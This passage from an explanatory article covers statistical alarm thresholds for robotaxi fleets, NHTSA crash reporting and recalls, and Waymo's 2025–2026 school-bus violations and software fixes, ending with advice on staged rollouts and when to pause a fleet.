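= 1 − 0.1353 × 7.267 ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percent

The sum in brackets covers zero to five events. The result, 1.7 percent, is the chance of six or more events in a month when nothing has changed. It is not the chance that nothing has changed when an alarm occurs, which also depends on how common real faults are. If a fault that triples the rate is present in one month out of 20, six or more events occur in 55 percent of the months with the fault and 1.7 percent of the others, so about 64 percent of alarms are genuine.

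Now suppose the operator watches 50 indicators, each with an expected count of two. Even if nothing is wrong, the chance that at least one reaches six in a given month is:

1 − 0.983^50 ≈ 0.57, or 57 percent

Staff who investigate a false alarm most months may stop taking alarms seriously. Raising the threshold to eight events cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 5 percent a month, but it also cuts the chance of detecting a tripled rate in the first month from 55 percent to 26 percent. A sensible compromise is to review the recordings at six events and restrict the service at eight, unless the review has already found a harmless cause. For something as dangerous as steering towards an oncoming car, a single event should be enough.

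The expected number of events has to scale with the distance driven. If the fleet doubles its distance, the operator should expect four events, and six or more will occur by chance in about one month in five. The operator also has to check for clusters. If all six taxis crossed the line at the same badly marked roadworks, the events weren't independent, and the operator has a single problem to fix at that site.

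### What American companies must report

A regulator can't see these internal counts unless it asks for them. In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and certain Level 2 systems. Before that, NHTSA learned of such crashes from news stories, police referrals or companies that chose to report them.

The reports can quickly lead to an investigation. On 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA that one of its cars had hit a child near a school in Santa Monica that day, and it filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation into how the cars should behave near schools, including whether they keep to the speed limit. According to Education Week (2026), Waymo replied that, in its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h), faster than its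 car did.

NHTSA changed the order, effective 16 June 2025. Companies no longer have to report some kinds of crash that had seldom led to follow-up, and only one company has to report each crash. Companies don't have to file a report for a month with no crashes. They must still report most of the crashes they had to report before the change.

From then until the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. These figures don't show which kind of system is safer, because NHTSA doesn't collect mileage under the order. If automated driving systems had driven 100 million miles in that period and Level 2 systems 10 billion, the rates would be 5.2 and 0.08 crashes per million miles. If Level 2 systems had driven only 1 billion miles, their rate would be ten times as high.

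The two counts also cover different events, because the order requires companies to report some minor crashes for automated driving systems that they don't have to report for Level 2. A robotaxi company records every bump, while a carmaker may never learn of a crash if the customer's car doesn't transmit data. Even comparing automated cars before and after June 2025 is risky, because the rule change alone could have reduced the number of reports.

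The reports are better suited to finding faults. NHTSA says its follow-up with companies contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. It is drafting a permanent regulation to replace the order. But companies don't have to report a car that breaks the law without hitting anything, as Waymo's cars did around school buses.

### From a report to a repair

NHTSA usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which it asks the company for data. If it suspects a safety defect, it can move on to an engineering analysis and then seek a recall, though companies often issue one before that. In a recall for a software fault, the company files a public report on the defect and sends the cars new software, so owners seldom need to visit a garage. If the problem persists, NHTSA can open a *recall query* to examine whether the remedy was adequate.

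Companies sometimes change faulty software long before they file a recall. NHTSA opened an evaluation of Waymo's driving system on 13 May 2024, and Waymo later recalled software that could make its cars hit gates and chains. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, the recall covered versions from before 7 November 2024, and nobody was injured. Waymo had already changed the software when it filed the recall in 2025, so the report served mainly as a public record of the fault. Outsiders can still use it to compare the company's explanation with how the cars behave afterwards.

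Ownership also affects how quickly a repair reaches the cars. Waymo owns its driverless cars and can update all of them itself. A carmaker that sells a Level 2 system may have to wait for customers to install the update, so it needs to monitor the old and new versions separately.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. On an undivided road, drivers in both directions have to stop and wait until the signals end.

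Waymo's Level 4 cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior, and by mid-September it was in wide use. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the new predictions sometimes caused the software to classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

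On 22 September, a driverless Waymo approached a school bus in Atlanta from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo first said the car couldn't see the lights and stop sign from its angle (Claims Journal, 2025). That would be a failure of perception, but the recall report describes a bad decision.

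NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October because of a single media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents were very likely to have happened before. Waymo's own monitoring had also logged a car on 22 September that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. A safety committee approved an urgent update on 30 October. The rollout began on 5 November and reached every affected car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event.

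The violations continued. On 1 December a Waymo in Austin passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. An Austin school official said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* that this showed the update had not solved the problem. The school district had documented 19 violations, according to an email from Topka at NHTSA, and asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused and called its fixes sufficient, but agreed to a recall.

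Waymo's safety board had decided on the recall on 2 December, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. In its 10 December report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and said that no collisions had resulted. But according to The Washington Times (2025), the Austin district alone had issued 20 citations by 5 December, and the district pointed to at least three incidents after the update. Waymo therefore did not link at least eight citations to the fault it had repaired, which suggests that the cars had more than one problem with school buses.

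One such problem appeared on 12 January 2026, when a remote worker wrongly told a car in Austin that a bus's signals weren't active. The repaired software had worked correctly up to that point, since the car stopped and requested help. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and that five other vehicles also passed the bus. A company can correct such an error across its whole fleet, whereas ticketing one driver doesn't teach others, so the human drivers' mistakes are a poor excuse for the Waymo's.

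### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026) reports that these are about three quarters of the cars Waymo owns. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025. The query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports six violations in Atlanta and 19 in Austin, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

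Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and that its cars "have received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that a recall query is not a finding that the remedy failed, and that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. As of 5 December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a result.

Most incidents came after the fix, but the weekly rate may still have fallen, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete. If just over half of the incidents came later, spread over the roughly 35 school weeks up to November 2026, the weekly rate fell by almost three quarters. If the same share came later but all by the end of March, a period of only about 15 school weeks, the rate fell by about 40 percent.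 If three quarters of the incidents came after the fix, all by the end of March, the rate rose by 80 percent.

The best measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for each car's number of such encounters. Publishing the totals would let outsiders judge the repair without revealing anything about the software.

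Waymo's figure of zero citations is easier to interpret. A car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer records the violation and somebody acts on it. The period from the end of March to the start of the query includes the summer holidays, but it also includes about 20 school weeks. At the rate of autumn 2025, when Waymo counted 12 citations in seven weeks, its cars would have received more than 30 in that time. If the districts kept enforcing the law as before, chance can't explain a fall to zero. Most likely, the first update was incomplete and later changes worked much better, though only NHTSA has the records to confirm this.

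### How an update creates a new fault

The feature that keeps Waymo's cars from blocking buses existed before August 2025 without causing this behaviour. A change to a different part of the software, the part that makes predictions, made the feature dangerous. Testing each part separately would probably have missed this.

Developers look for such side effects with *regression tests*, which repeat earlier scenarios after every change to check that the car still passes. But the August software passes a school-bus scenario that ends as soon as the car stops. The simulation has to continue until the bus retracts its arm, perhaps a minute later, to show that the car sets off too soon. After finding such a fault, the developer should add the scenario to the regression tests, varying the direction of approach, the traffic behind the car and the length of the stop.

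No set of tests covers everything, so developers also release updates in stages. Suppose a company installs new software on 5 percent of a fleet that drives two million miles a week. Those cars drive about 100,000 miles a week, so a fault that appears once per 50,000 miles will probably show up within days, while the other 95 percent still run the old version.

A rarer fault can easily go unnoticed at this stage. Waymo's 12 citations in seven weeks are about one per 1.2 million miles, so 5 percent of the fleet would have received one every 12 weeks on average. Internal monitoring finds more events than the police do, but a company that waits a week before updating the rest of its cars would still have a good chance of missing the problem. It is more likely to catch the problem if it sends the first updated cars to places where they meet many school buses and checks every encounter instead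 of waiting for a complaint.

An urgent repair leaves less time for all this. Waymo began installing its update six days after approving it and took another 12 days to reach the whole fleet. The last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November, during the installation. Updating every car at once would have corrected the known fault sooner, but it would also have spread any new fault to the whole fleet. Returning to the previous version, called a *rollback*, is sometimes quicker, but it brings back any faults the newer version had corrected.

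### When to stop the cars

The operator should stop the whole fleet if a fault could kill someone and no narrower restriction or rollback would reliably prevent a death. A single unexplained swerve into oncoming traffic meets that test. Unless it is dangerous to keep driving, the cars should finish their trips and return to the depot, because thousands of cars stopping where they are would block the roads, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco blackout.

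For most faults a narrower restriction is enough. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road only during certain hours on school days. Waymo had an argument for refusing, because its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and some passengers would have switched to human-driven cars. But by December 2025 violations had continued after a repair meant to end them, nobody had publicly explained why, and children were at risk. A temporary pause during those hours, or a ban on streets where buses were picking up children, would have been the better decision.

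The operator also needs a condition for resuming the service, or a pause may end just because public attention has moved on. To show, at 95 percent confidence, that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, the operator would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, by the same rule as for deaths. Cars with a supervisor on board could collect these encounters without exposing children to the unsupervised software, provided the operator counts each time the supervisor has to brake as a violation.
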